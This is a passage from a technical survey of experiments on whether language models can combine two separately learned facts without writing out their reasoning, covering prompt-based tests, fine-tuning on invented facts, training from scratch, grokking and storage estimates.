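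Tang and colleagues had found that models from 2023 reasoned worse when relations were written as symbols. Pashby's pairs show that the problem remained in 2026 for models answering directly, even with clear definitions. They don't show which part of the task causes it, because the versions with made-up words are longer, may give the facts in a different order, and require the model to look up each definition before combining anything.

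Renaming relations is therefore riskier than renaming people. An invented name only has to refer to the same person throughout, but an invented relation also needs a meaning that the model would normally get from a familiar word. Testers measuring how well a model combines facts should usually keep "parent" as it is. If the relation words must change, one-hop questions in the same words would show whether the model can use the definitions. For example, the prompt could state nuk(Ines, Dana) and ask for Dana's parent. Asking for a person instead of a relationship would also mean the model doesn't have to pick the right kinship term.

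### The same kind of chain from the prompt and from memory

The tests above don't test recall, so they can't show how much harder it is to combine facts from memory. Detkov and colleagues measured this in ImplicitHop by testing models on chains of facts from Wikidata, both with the facts in the prompt and from memory. They tested recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning switched off so that the models had to answer directly.

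The researchers used 30 relations that have a single value, such as a film's director, a company's founder or a person's father. A program made chains of up to six hops by walking at random from one popular entity to the next. A two-hop chain might go from *Jaws* to its director, then to the director's birth year. The program removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours, or in which one entity's name contained the name of a later one. This left 200 chains of each length.

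In the memory test, the prompt contained only the question, and a chain counted only if the model knew each of its individual facts. In the prompt test, the researchers stated the facts but gave every entity an invented name, and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. A model that picked the end of one of the 17 chains at random would be right about 6% of the time.

At two hops, every model answered 100% of the questions correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% from memory. The models could therefore follow a silent two-hop chain, and they could retrieve each fact from their weights separately, but they often failed when they had to do both.

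The true difference may be larger, because the memory scores could include some stored answers. Wikidata normally has no direct link from a grandchild to a grandparent, so a chain from George W. Bush through his father to Prescott Bush could pass the filter, although Wikipedia states the relationship directly. The search behind SOCRATES would remove such a question. The prompt test avoids this problem because its names are invented.

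Transformers may combine facts in the prompt more easily than facts stored in their weights because every layer can attend to the prompt. A model that identifies the bridge entity in a late layer can still retrieve the second fact from the prompt, even if the layers that could have recalled that fact from the weights come earlier. Detkov and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Longer chains were harder in both tests. From four hops on, no model got more than 12% right from memory. This is a steeper fall than we would expect if every join were equally hard. A two-hop question has one join and a four-hop question has three, so a model that succeeded at each join 64% of the time would get about 26% of four-hop questions right. With the facts in the prompt, every model scored at least 94% at three hops, but scores fell on longer chains. Kimi fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58%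 at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek was no better than chance by five hops, and Nemotron by six.

In a third version, the prompt gave the facts with their real names, so a model could use both the text and its memory. At six hops, the models scored 36% to 71%, compared with 4% to 29% when the prompt used invented names and 2% to 6% from memory alone. The models may have used what they remembered to skip part of the chain, or the real names may have made the chain easier to follow. Either way, a tester who supplied the facts without changing the names would have greatly overestimated how well these models combine facts from the prompt alone.

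In SynthWorlds, by contrast, real names gave no advantage once the model had all the documents. The questions had at most four hops and the model could write out its reasoning, so it needed less help from memory. Changing the names seems to matter most when questions have many hops and the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

Detkov and colleagues got very different results from a more abstract test. The prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, each labelled with two letters, and the model had to name a point exactly two hops from a given one. All 15 models tested could name a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time, but a point two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. By a rough calculation, a random guess would be right about 14% of the time, so the weakest models did no better than guessing.

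Both tests put all the facts in the prompt and ask for two hops, but the network adds other difficulties. A typical point has three neighbours, so there are many paths to follow, and no relation names show which one to take. The model also has to exclude points it could reach in one hop. "Who is Dana's grandparent?" is much more like the Wikidata chains, because the relation determines which way to go at each step. A sibling question is a little closer to the network, since the model can get it wrong by going from Dana to Ines and straight back to Dana.

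### Small models that fail with the facts in view

Although a language model can score perfectly on two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt, the task isn't easy for every model. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (2026) shows this using 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters (weights), trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of web text.

The test has seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, as in "Ann was born in the year of 1987." Three more each match a new person to one of the first three, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann." The model has to complete the last sentence, "Bob was born in the year of". The names and years are random, so the model can't answer from memory.

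The 8-billion-parameter transformers got about half the questions right, compared with a third for guessing. All the other models stayed within five percentage points of guessing, including non-transformer models that process text through a fixed-size memory. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no noticeable difference, and the models did no better on two-hop questions about cities or colleges than on those about birth years.

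The researchers also ran a one-hop version, in which the prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them. Every model scored at least 99%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text had mostly removed the largest transformers' advantage on two-hop questions, but with the same text added here, the transformers still found the right year almost every time. These models could reliably find a fact in the prompt and still fail to use it to find another.

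The difference from ImplicitHop's 100% probably comes more from the models than from the questions. Detkov and colleagues tested finished models, which are far larger than those in Part 4.2 and had further training after pretraining. The models in Part 4.2 had only pretraining, on much less text than developers now typically use. The researchers in Part 4.2 think that larger models may well learn the skill, and that later training tends to sharpen existing abilities more than it adds new ones.

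The tasks differ too. ImplicitHop's chains use ordinary relations like "director", and a model with further training has had practice answering questions about them. In the birth-year test, a model has to continue a text, and the first hop depends on the less common phrase "born in the same year as". The birth-year test should be easier in other ways, because it has only three possible answers and Ann's year comes before the sentence that pairs her with Bob. A model could therefore already connect Bob to 1987 while reading that sentence.

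Factors other than size also matter. In earlier work from the same series, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters and extra connections between neighbouring tokens quickly became almost perfect at a multi-hop lookup task when trained on data full of examples of it. Models seem to learn the skill much more slowly from ordinary web text, so the researchers recommend adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining.

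## Tests that teach a pretrained model new facts

To put new facts into a pretrained model's weights, testers usually fine-tune it on invented ones, such as "Tarn's parent is Oskel". They then check closed-book that the model recalls each fact, and ask a question that needs two of them. Unlike a test with the facts in the prompt, this one requires the model to recall the facts as well as combine them.

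If the model correctly names Brume as Tarn's grandparent, the answer can't come from pretraining, since the names are invented. The tester also writes the fine-tuning text, so they can easily check whether Tarn and Brume ever appear together there. The model could still guess correctly, but the tester can calculate how often that would happen.

Failure is harder to interpret. The recall check shows that the model has both facts, but the model may store a fact learned from a few dozen fine-tuning sentences differently from one learned from many kinds of documents during pretraining. If so, a failure to combine invented facts may reveal little about how the model handles real ones.

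### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues published four experiments on this question in 2024 and revised them in 2025. They generated 693 sets of three names: a person, that person's spouse, and the city where the spouse was born. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. The names are odd because each had to be a single token for Llama 3. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and Hay is the bridge entity.

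For 450 of the sets, the researchers trained the models on both one-hop questions and on the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once directly. These sets served as worked examples of combining facts. For the other 243 sets, they trained the models only on the one-hop questions and kept the two-hop question for the test. Each question and answer came in 30 paraphrases, to help the models learn the fact and not just one wording of it. That made 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

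All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) recalled the single facts well and answered most of the new two-hop questions correctly with a chain of thought. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also compared the probability of the correct cities with that of the same cities shuffled among the questions. The two probabilities were nearly identical throughout training, so there was no sign of partial learning either.

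The recall check reused one-hop questions from training, so a model could have passed it by memorising their wording. The chain-of-thought results make this unlikely, because the models had to use the same facts in questions they hadn't seen.

The researchers then tried to fix the failure by training the marriages into roughly the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12, so that Llama could find Hay early enough to look up the city. After that, they trained all the layers on the two-hop examples. The accuracy of latent answers stayed close to chance. The order of the layers was already unlikely to be the whole explanation, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, which should have allowed about 50% accuracy.

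Next, they added a training target for the model's internal state. At the end of a phrase like "Russ's spouse", training pushed the state in layer 10 towards Hay. One version aimed for a state that the logit lens would decode as "Hay", and another for the numbers that represent the word "Hay" when the model reads it as input. The model learned to do this for the couples in the two-hop training examples, but not for the others, and its latent answers didn't improve. The researchers acknowledge that the target encouraged the model to find Hay, but not to use Hay in a second lookup.

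### Putting both facts in one document

Latent answers did prove more accurate than chance when a single training document stated a couple's marriage and then the spouse's birthplace. They were also more accurate than chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model may succeed with shared documents because it directly associates Russ with Showing, which would let it give the right city without using Hay. The fine-tuning text would have created this shortcut.

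To make the documents more like ordinary writing, the researchers put other text between the two facts. Remarks about the couple's heights and climbing trips had little effect on accuracy. Facts about three other couples lowered it, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the correct city was still more probable than a random one.

These results don't separate composition from association. A document about four couples mentions four cities, so a model that linked Russ equally to all four would pick the right one a quarter of the time, which is far above chance if the test set has many cities. Knowing how often the model wrongly chose another city from the same document would help, but the researchers didn't measure that.

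### One invented fact and one real one

In the fourth experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts linking an invented person to a real bridge entity, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked about Scala without naming it, for example when Nadia's favourite language came out. To answer, the model had to recall the invented fact from fine-tuning and a real fact about Scala from pretraining.

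The test used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, on subjects such as programming languages and countries of birth, with 63 kinds of two-hop question. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, clearly above chance. If nearly all of those correct answers came from questions where it knew the real fact, its latent composability was roughly 20/65, or 31%.

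This is strong evidence of latent composition, because no document connects Nadia to Martin Odersky. A few of the successes may have needed only one recalled fact. In one example, Nadia Virtanen was born in Finland, where her surname is common, so a model might infer the country from her name, though it could not infer her favourite programming language that way.

In this experiment, the researchers did not paraphrase the facts, trained for 20 passes through the data instead of one, and used a different learning rate. Preliminary tests suggested that none of these changes explained why the model could now combine facts. The remaining difference was that one of the facts came from pretraining.

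### Do fine-tuned facts behave like pretrained ones?

Balesni and colleagues think the problem may come from the bridge entity's two roles. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to reach an internal state that produces the word "Hay". To look up Hay's birthplace, the model needs a state like the one it has after reading "Hay". If it learned the two facts separately, nothing in training has made those states match. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it.

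A real entity such as Scala may be easier to use because it appeared in both roles many times in the model's training data. This fits a result from Zhang and colleagues, whose small models failed when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own. But Balesni and colleagues were surprised that the mixed facts worked and left the reason to future research.

The researchers say the total failure with two invented facts may be a "spurious failure", caused by the artificial experiment rather than a real limit on the model. Each spouse appeared in only two facts, whereas a real person or place appears in many. If the researchers had stopped after the first three experiments, they might have concluded that language models can't combine facts learned apart without writing out their reasoning. The fourth experiment shows that this conclusion would have been wrong, though it would have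 reassured people who supervise AI systems by reading their chains of thought. However, the researchers also point out that the reversal curse affects both pretrained and fine-tuned facts, so the two can't be entirely different.

Shi (2026) looked at this mismatch more closely in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* by changing facts about real people. In an illustrative example, a model learns through fine-tuning that someone is now a citizen of Japan, then has to name the head of state of that person's country. As with Scala, the model already knows the bridge entity and the fact needed for the second hop.

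After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but answered only 30% of 213 such two-hop questions correctly. They often answered with the bridge entity, as if the question had asked for the country. They had answered just over half correctly on the same chains with the original facts.

Shi then examined the model's internal state at the words that describe the bridge entity, such as "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5-7B, the state in layer 24 of 28 was closer to the new entity than to the old one for only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. The model could state the new fact, but it usually still used the old entity for the second hop.

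Replacing that state shows that it caused many of the failures. Shi recorded the model's state as it read the new entity's name in a neutral sentence, then copied the recorded state into a middle layer where the model read the description. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%, so the model could do the second lookup once it had the right entity in a usable form.

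A training method called LEGIBLE builds on this result. While the model learns a new fact, an extra target pulls its state at the description towards its state when reading the new entity's name. Training includes no two-hop questions, yet the models did better on the new facts than they had on the original ones:

| Model | Original facts | New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | New facts, LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
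| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

Because the people are real, the scores for the original facts may include stored answers, which could exaggerate the gap between pretrained and fine-tuned facts. Changing a real person's country also leaves the old fact competing with the new one, which can't happen with an invented person. The experiment that copied internal states is less open to these objections, and it supports the idea that ordinary fine-tuning stores new facts in a form that is hard to use for a second hop.

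Models use fine-tuned facts much more easily when those facts come last in the chain, where models given ordinary fine-tuning answered correctly 81% to 89% of the time. However, Shi fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each case, so a copy could succeed by repeating the answer it had just learned.

None of this explains why the models failed completely with two invented facts. LEGIBLE works by copying a model's existing representation of a familiar entity such as Japan. A model has no comparable representation of Hay, who appears only in the fine-tuning data.

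### Hiding the person in the middle

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, found that the wording of the fine-tuning sentences can matter enormously. They took networks of about 512 people from Wikidata, gave everyone a new name, and tested three kinds of rule:

- **Composition:** a parent's parent is a grandparent.
- **Inverse:** if Tarn's successor is Oskel, then Oskel's predecessor is Tarn.
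- **Parent and child:** if Dana's parent is Ines, then Ines's child is Dana.

The researchers fine-tuned four Gemma and Qwen models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on sentences about these networks. In one version, the sentences named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". In the other, they left that person unnamed, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included sentences that stated single facts. The models were tested on completing sentences left out of training, such as "Dana's grandparent is". The researchers counted whichever name in the network the model rated most probable as its answer, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time.

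When the sentences named the middle person, the models averaged 1% on the composition and inverse questions. When the sentences hid that person, the models averaged 73% on composition and 45% on inverses. Neither version worked for parent and child.

The models could have reached 73% without combining two separately learned facts. Training left out "Dana's grandparent is Vera" but included "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which means the same thing. A model could store the link between Dana and Vera, learn that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and answer without using any fact about Ines. This requires more than repeating a sentence but much less than joining facts from different documents.

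Detkov and Thomson point out this shortcut themselves. They tested its effect in an artificial world of 1,024 numbered states, using small transformers trained from scratch. Removing the paths that gave away the answers lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%, still far above chance. This suggests that hiding the middle step can teach some real composition, but they didn't repeat the test with language models.

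The inverse result doesn't have this problem, because the training data never stated the missing direction in other words. It is evidence that hiding intermediate names can help a model reverse a relation, which is a different skill from combining two facts.

"Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" contains both facts needed for the grandparent question, in the right order, yet the models answered it correctly only 1% of the time. This is probably because "Ines, whose parent is" is enough for the model to predict "Vera" without connecting Vera to Dana. When the sentence leaves out Ines, the model has to predict Vera from Dana.

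### The same test with articles

Detkov and Thomson repeated the grandparent test with larger models and more natural text. They used networks of 1,019 and 4,086 renamed people and gave each person a short Wikipedia-style article. A language model wrote a paragraph about the person's career, based on facts about somebody else, and a program added sentences about the person's family.

In one article, Charity Hopkins is the daughter of Sophie Lane and Harry Choi. The version that hides the middle person adds that her "mother's father was Andrew Ling", while the other adds that her mother was Sophie Lane, "whose father was Andrew Ling". The model must then name Charity's maternal grandfather. To teach the format, training also included questions about the parents of half the people, and about any of those people's grandparents who weren't part of the test.

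The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, once for each condition. These are the ranges across the three models for the grandparents left out of training:

| People | Middle person named | Middle person hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1,019 | 0% to 0.6% | 87% to 90% |
| 4,086 | 0% to 0.1% | 73% to 75% |

Under both versions, the models correctly answered at least 84% of questions about grandparents stated in the training data, so they had learned the question format and what words like "maternal grandfather" meant. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

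These results conflict less with those of Balesni and colleagues than they appear to from the percentages. When Balesni and colleagues kept two invented facts in separate documents, no training text stated the connection between Russ and Showing in any form. The articles that led to high scores stated the connection between Charity and Andrew Ling, and the question only reworded it. The articles that named Sophie Lane gave the two facts but not the connection, and the model failed to combine them, as Balesni and colleagues' models did.

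Two studies conflict on whether models can combine facts stated in the same document. Balesni and colleagues' models scored above chance when one document stated both facts and named the bridge entity, while Detkov and Thomson's gained almost nothing from a single sentence that did the same. Co-occurrence therefore isn't always enough to create a useful association. The studies used different models, relations and training examples, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

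More specifically, the failure on parent and child occurs because parents in the Wikidata network have 2.5 children on average. Going from Dana to her parent and then to that parent's child leads back to Dana only some of the time, and often leads to Milo instead. In an artificial family tree where every parent had one child, a small transformer trained with hidden steps recovered 99% of the missing relations. This fell to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, and to at most 3% when the chance was 75% or more.

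This makes it risky to test sibling questions after teaching a model only who people's parents are. Every parent in such a test has at least two children, and models are worst at inferring the child relation in that case.

### Teaching a model most of Wikidata

He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, trained two sizes each of T5 and Llama 2 on real facts, using 46 million Wikidata triples that covered 10.5 million entities. Given a subject and a relation, the model had to produce the object. The largest model, Llama 2 13B, reached an F1 score of 82 out of 100 on a sample of the triples it had trained on.

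The researchers then asked for facts that were missing from the training triples but followed from them. For composition, they used eight rules with 150 examples each, and every example required combining two facts from the training data. One rule covers a father's father and another covers a mother's mother.

Training on Wikidata improved the models' answers to these questions up to a point, after which memorising more triples didn't help. The models improved much less on inverse questions, such as naming a father's child after learning who the child's father is. The inverse test covered seven pairs of relations, including "sibling", which is its own inverse. For that relation, a model that has learned that Dana's sibling is Milo only has to swap the names to conclude that Milo's sibling is Dana.

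The composition result is weak evidence that the models combined facts, because the people and places kept their real names, so the Wikipedia confound remains. He et al. even removed every subject without a Wikipedia page. Training on millions of triples could have made stored answers easier to retrieve without teaching the models to combine facts.

For six of the eight rules, a model can also often guess the answer from a name or title. Four of these have a country as the answer, such as where someone was born or buried, and two have the language of a work. Answers for the two family rules are harder to guess, but an overall score for all eight doesn't show how well the models did on those two.

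Some of the improvement over the original models could also come from a change of format. Before training on Wikidata, the models answered questions in ordinary English. Afterwards, they received a subject and relation in the same format as the training triples. Renaming the entities, as Detkov and Thomson did, would remove the stored answers, though doing so consistently would be difficult at this scale.

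### Learning the style instead of the facts

Even with invented facts, a model can improve on a test without learning those facts. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to invent 100 events and write about each in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers used only those it couldn't answer without seeing the relevant document. These questions are about single facts, but the problem they reveal also applies to two-hop tests.

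The researchers fine-tuned models on documents about two thirds of the events, mixed with a much larger amount of ordinary web text. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions about all the events, including the third that training had left out. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
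| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. Training on web text alone produced no such gain, so the improvement came from the fictional documents. But most of it can't have come from learning the particular facts tested. The model had probably learned what sort of answer is likely in such text.

The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions and was a common wrong choice before training. The model learned to stop choosing it, which accounts for some of the gain for both groups of events. When the researchers excluded those cases, the model still learned to answer 21% of the questions it had first got wrong about events in training, and 19% of those about the other events. GPT-4o may also have reused ideas across events, which would make some answers easier to guess.

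The researchers also trained models on structured lists that stated each event's people, places and details more plainly. The models quickly memorised the lists but improved less on the questions than they did after training on the varied documents.

The best control for a two-hop test is to ask the same kind of question about invented people who never appeared in training. Any improvement on those questions comes from learning the style, the format or the likely answers. Balesni and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling the correct cities among the questions. A model that had learned only which words are cities would give the shuffled answers the same probability as the correct ones.

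As a different safeguard, Detkov and Thomson use the same people and relations in both versions of their sentences, so familiarity with the names can't explain a difference as large as 73% against 1%. The test by He and colleagues has no equivalent. A model trained on 46 million triples has had a lot of practice guessing Wikidata's usual answers, and asking it about people whose triples were left out of training would show how much that practice helps.

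## Tests on models trained from scratch on a known corpus

A tester who fine-tunes a model doesn't know everything in its pretraining data, or whether the model stores late-learned facts in the same way as early ones. Both problems disappear if a program writes all the training text and a new model is trained only on that text. The tester can then search the whole corpus for a sentence that connects Dana to Vera. Training from scratch doesn't provide this control by itself. For example, the models in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* were trained on more web text than anyone could read and check.

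These models are tiny by current standards, and their training text contains little apart from the facts, so the results may not carry over to a model trained on the web.

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) chose this design because they couldn't interpret the answers of ordinary models. BERT and a similar model almost always gave consistent answers about capitals, whether the question started from the city or the country. But a Google search returned 54,800 pages with the phrase "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 with the reverse wording, so the models could have read both wordings.

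Researchers trained BERT from scratch on triples made of meaningless labels, with a separate corpus for each of six logical rules. The composition rule was like inferring a grandparent from two parent facts. Its corpus gave both parent facts for every chain and the grandparent fact for nine chains in ten. BERT learned the training facts almost perfectly, but when asked for the missing grandparents, it got 0.01% right.

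BERT scored much higher on symmetric relations such as "sibling", at 98%, but it treated every relation as symmetric, including those that linked entities at random. Even after the researchers added relations that clearly ran one way, it treated only 15% of the held-out cases as one-way. Such a model would correctly infer from "Dana's sibling is Milo" that Milo's sibling is Dana, but it would also infer from "Dana's parent is Ines" that Ines's parent is Dana. A model that scores high on a rule therefore needs a second test on relations that don't follow the rule.

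Composition improved when Kassner and colleagues arranged the entities in groups of ten, with every member of one group related to every member of another. Precision peaked at 76%, and they concluded that models can learn two-hop rules from richly structured data. But on average, the training data already linked each subject to nine of the ten members of the answer's group through the tested relation, and it also included each entity's group membership. A simpler explanation is that BERT could have filled in the tenth member without using a bridge entity.

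### Why each person needs several biographies

The 2023 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* used English sentences instead of bare triples. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people, giving their date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and city of work. It wrote each sentence from one of about 50 templates.

Models memorised these biographies almost word for word, but when each person had only one biography, fine-tuned models correctly answered 9.7% of questions about people left out of fine-tuning. Giving each person five biographies raised accuracy to 41% when only the wording differed, 70% when only the sentence order differed, and 96.6% when both did. Even a model with 682 million weights still failed on these questions after 1,350 passes through the single biographies.

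To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the classifier could barely read the employer until the word just before it. The model had learned to predict the employer from earlier details, such as the date of birth and the university, instead of connecting it to the person's name. A question that gives only the name supplies none of those details. When the model had been trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared.

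Giving varied biographies to only some of the people also improved answers about the rest. Mixing questions about half the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography.

If a corpus states each fact, such as "Dana's parent is Ines", only once and always in the same place, a model trained on it may be unable to answer one-hop questions about those facts. A two-hop test would then have few or no questions on which to measure latent composability.

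### One group in combined facts and one never

In June 2026, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* extended these biographies to two-hop questions. Each of 100,000 invented people also had one friend and one enemy, so a question could ask for the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers split the people into two groups of 50,000, and everyone's friend and enemy came from their own group.

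Each person had five shuffled biographies. For people in the exposed group, the researchers also added text that combined facts. Some of this text omitted the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford") and some named it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). They wrote both kinds as English sentences and as triples, and tried nine mixtures. No one in the unexposed group appeared in a combined fact.

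The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, from scratch on each mixture. They then fine-tuned it on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the whole unexposed group. It had to answer directly:

| Text added for the exposed group | Exposed, one hop | Exposed, two hops | Unexposed, one hop | Unexposed, two hops |
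|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8% | 97% | 1% |
| Single facts as triples | 97% | 8% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge hidden | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 97% | 8% | 89% | 1% |
| Triples, bridge hidden | 97% | 79% | 40% | 1% |
| Triples, bridge named | 98% | 8% | 38% | 2% |
| Triples, both kinds | 98% | 79% | 50% | 1% |
| Sentences, both kinds | 91% | 73% | 79% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples, both kinds | 99% | 83% | 83% | 1% |
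| All of these | 99% | 79% | 80% | 1% |

None of the mixtures helped with two-hop questions about the unexposed group. The model answered 0% of these questions correctly even when it got both single facts right, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure. Without added text, larger versions of GPT-2 with 354 million and 774 million weights also scored 1%.

The 83% for the exposed group comes from lenient marking, which counts an answer as correct if its first token is right. The same mixture scored 60% when the researchers included only questions for which the model knew both single facts. Leaving out the other questions should have raised the score, so the lower figure probably reflects stricter marking.

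More importantly, the model may have stored these answers. The researchers kept two-hop questions about the test people out of fine-tuning, but they don't mention keeping combined facts about those people out of pretraining. If the model has read that Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford, a question about where his friend was born only rewords that sentence. The researchers suspect that the added text taught associations specific to each person instead of a general ability to combine facts.

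The effect of naming the bridge entity fits this explanation, and so do the logit lens results. Text that always named the entity did not help, as in Detkov and Thomson's fine-tuning tests, while text that hid it made the model connect the person directly to the answer. The logit lens showed that models trained on text naming the entity strongly predicted its name, but these models could still score only 8%. It showed no sign of the name in the model trained on triples hiding the entity, and that model scored 79%.

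The added text usually made up 70% of the training material, which left less room for the ordinary biographies, and one-hop accuracy for the unexposed group fell as low as 38%. A different balance might have worked better, but the researchers tried only one for each mixture. They also tested just two relations between people, both assigned at random, and ran each experiment once. They leave open whether related facts that naturally appear together in long documents could replace the added text.

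### Success long after memorisation

An earlier experiment shows more precisely which kind of exposure matters. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on a random network of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in total. The model saw 5% of these facts only on their own. The researchers combined the other 95% into two-hop facts, used some of these combinations for training and held back others for the test.

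The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts had never exceeded 9.2%. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy approached 100%. Success that comes long after a model has memorised its training data is called grokking. But on combinations of the set-aside facts, the model scored zero even after 2 million steps.

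The model's success with familiar facts is better evidence of composition than the 83% in the exposure study, because training never stated the held-out combinations in any form. This success depended on the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts in training. The main run used 7.2 two-hop facts for each single fact. With 18, the model reached 96.7% on the held-out combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities without changing the ratio made no real difference.

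Wang and colleagues tracked how the model changed during training. At first, it mostly connected the head entity and the two relations directly to an answer. Later, the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. An ordinary transformer can't return to its lower layers, so it needs a second copy of that fact higher up. Training leads the model to store this copy only if the fact appears as the second hop of some combination. The set-aside facts never did, so the upper layers had no copy of them.

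### What it costs to store a grandparent

Wang and colleagues propose that a model that has already memorised every training answer switches to composing them because composition requires less storage. They trained with weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's weights towards zero and so favours solutions that need less stored information. Increasing weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

The amount of storage is easy to estimate. Picking one person out of 100,000 takes log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Storing four grandparents separately therefore adds about 66 bits per person. A model that composes the answers from parent facts doesn't need those bits, but it may need a second copy of the parents:

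| What the model stores | Names per person | Bits per person |
|---|---|---|
| Two parents, once | 2 | 33.2 |
| Two parents, twice | 4 | 66.4 |
| Two parents and four grandparents | 6 | 99.7 |

The second copy halves the saving, from 66 bits to 33. With more relations, composition saves much more. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compare three ways to store the answers to two-hop questions. With N people and R relations between them, the totals in bits are:

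```
one copy of each fact        N × R × log2(N)
two copies of each fact      2 × N × R × log2(N)
each two-hop answer alone    N × R × R × log2(N)
```

For 100,000 people and the 17 relations used in the study, storage comes to about 282 bits per person with one copy, 565 with two, and 4,800 if the model stores every two-hop answer.

To find out which method models use, the researchers trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million weights on facts about up to 250,000 invented people. They used how well each model predicted the answers to estimate how much information it held. Earlier work had found a limit of about 2 bits per weight. A model that appears to hold more than that has probably stored the facts more efficiently than the calculation assumes.

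When the models answered without a chain of thought, the assumption that they stored each fact twice fitted their capacity limit far better than either alternative. When they used a chain of thought, which feeds the bridge entity back in at the first layer, they used their storage more efficiently and came close to the limit expected if each fact were stored once.

The researchers also held back seven kinds of two-hop question, such as those with a particular first entity or a particular second fact, and the results all fitted the two-copy explanation. But they found no trace of the bridge entity in the models' internal states. They don't treat the storage result as conclusive, because it relies on the 2-bit limit and their one-hop models reached only about 1.6 bits per weight.

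Some very small models kept memorising two-hop answers separately, although composing them would have worked better. A model with spare capacity may also keep memorising, since it has room to store the answers separately. At 2 bits per weight, GPT-2 Small could hold about 248 million bits. In the exposure study, each of the 50,000 exposed people had 16 two-hop answers. Storing them all would take at most about 13 million bits, so the model could easily have memorised every two-hop answer in its training text.

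### Ways to avoid the second copy

Later researchers tried to make models combine facts that had appeared only separately in training. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* kept every two-hop question out of training and added only examples like "Ines" followed by "Ines". When there was only one possible relation for the first hop, small GPT-2 models answered almost all the two-hop questions correctly, but they failed without the extra examples. Accuracy fell as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine, and models built like Llama, Qwen and Gemma showed the same decline.

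The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which each word in the question adds points to the possible answers. Training on the fact that Ines is Dana's parent makes "Dana" add points to Ines. Training also makes "Ines" add points both to Ines herself, because of the extra examples, and to her parent, Vera. Since training favours solutions that reuse patterns, "Dana" also comes to add points to Vera. The second relation then adds points to names that can be final answers, so Vera scores highest.

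The researchers call this a shortcut, because the model reaches Vera without first identifying Ines as Dana's parent. It happens even when the two parent facts are in separate documents and Dana and Vera never appear together, because training connects them through Ines. The shortcut also explains why more relations make questions harder. If Dana has a parent, a boss and a friend, her name adds points to answers reached through all three, and the model can't easily separate the correct answer from the others.

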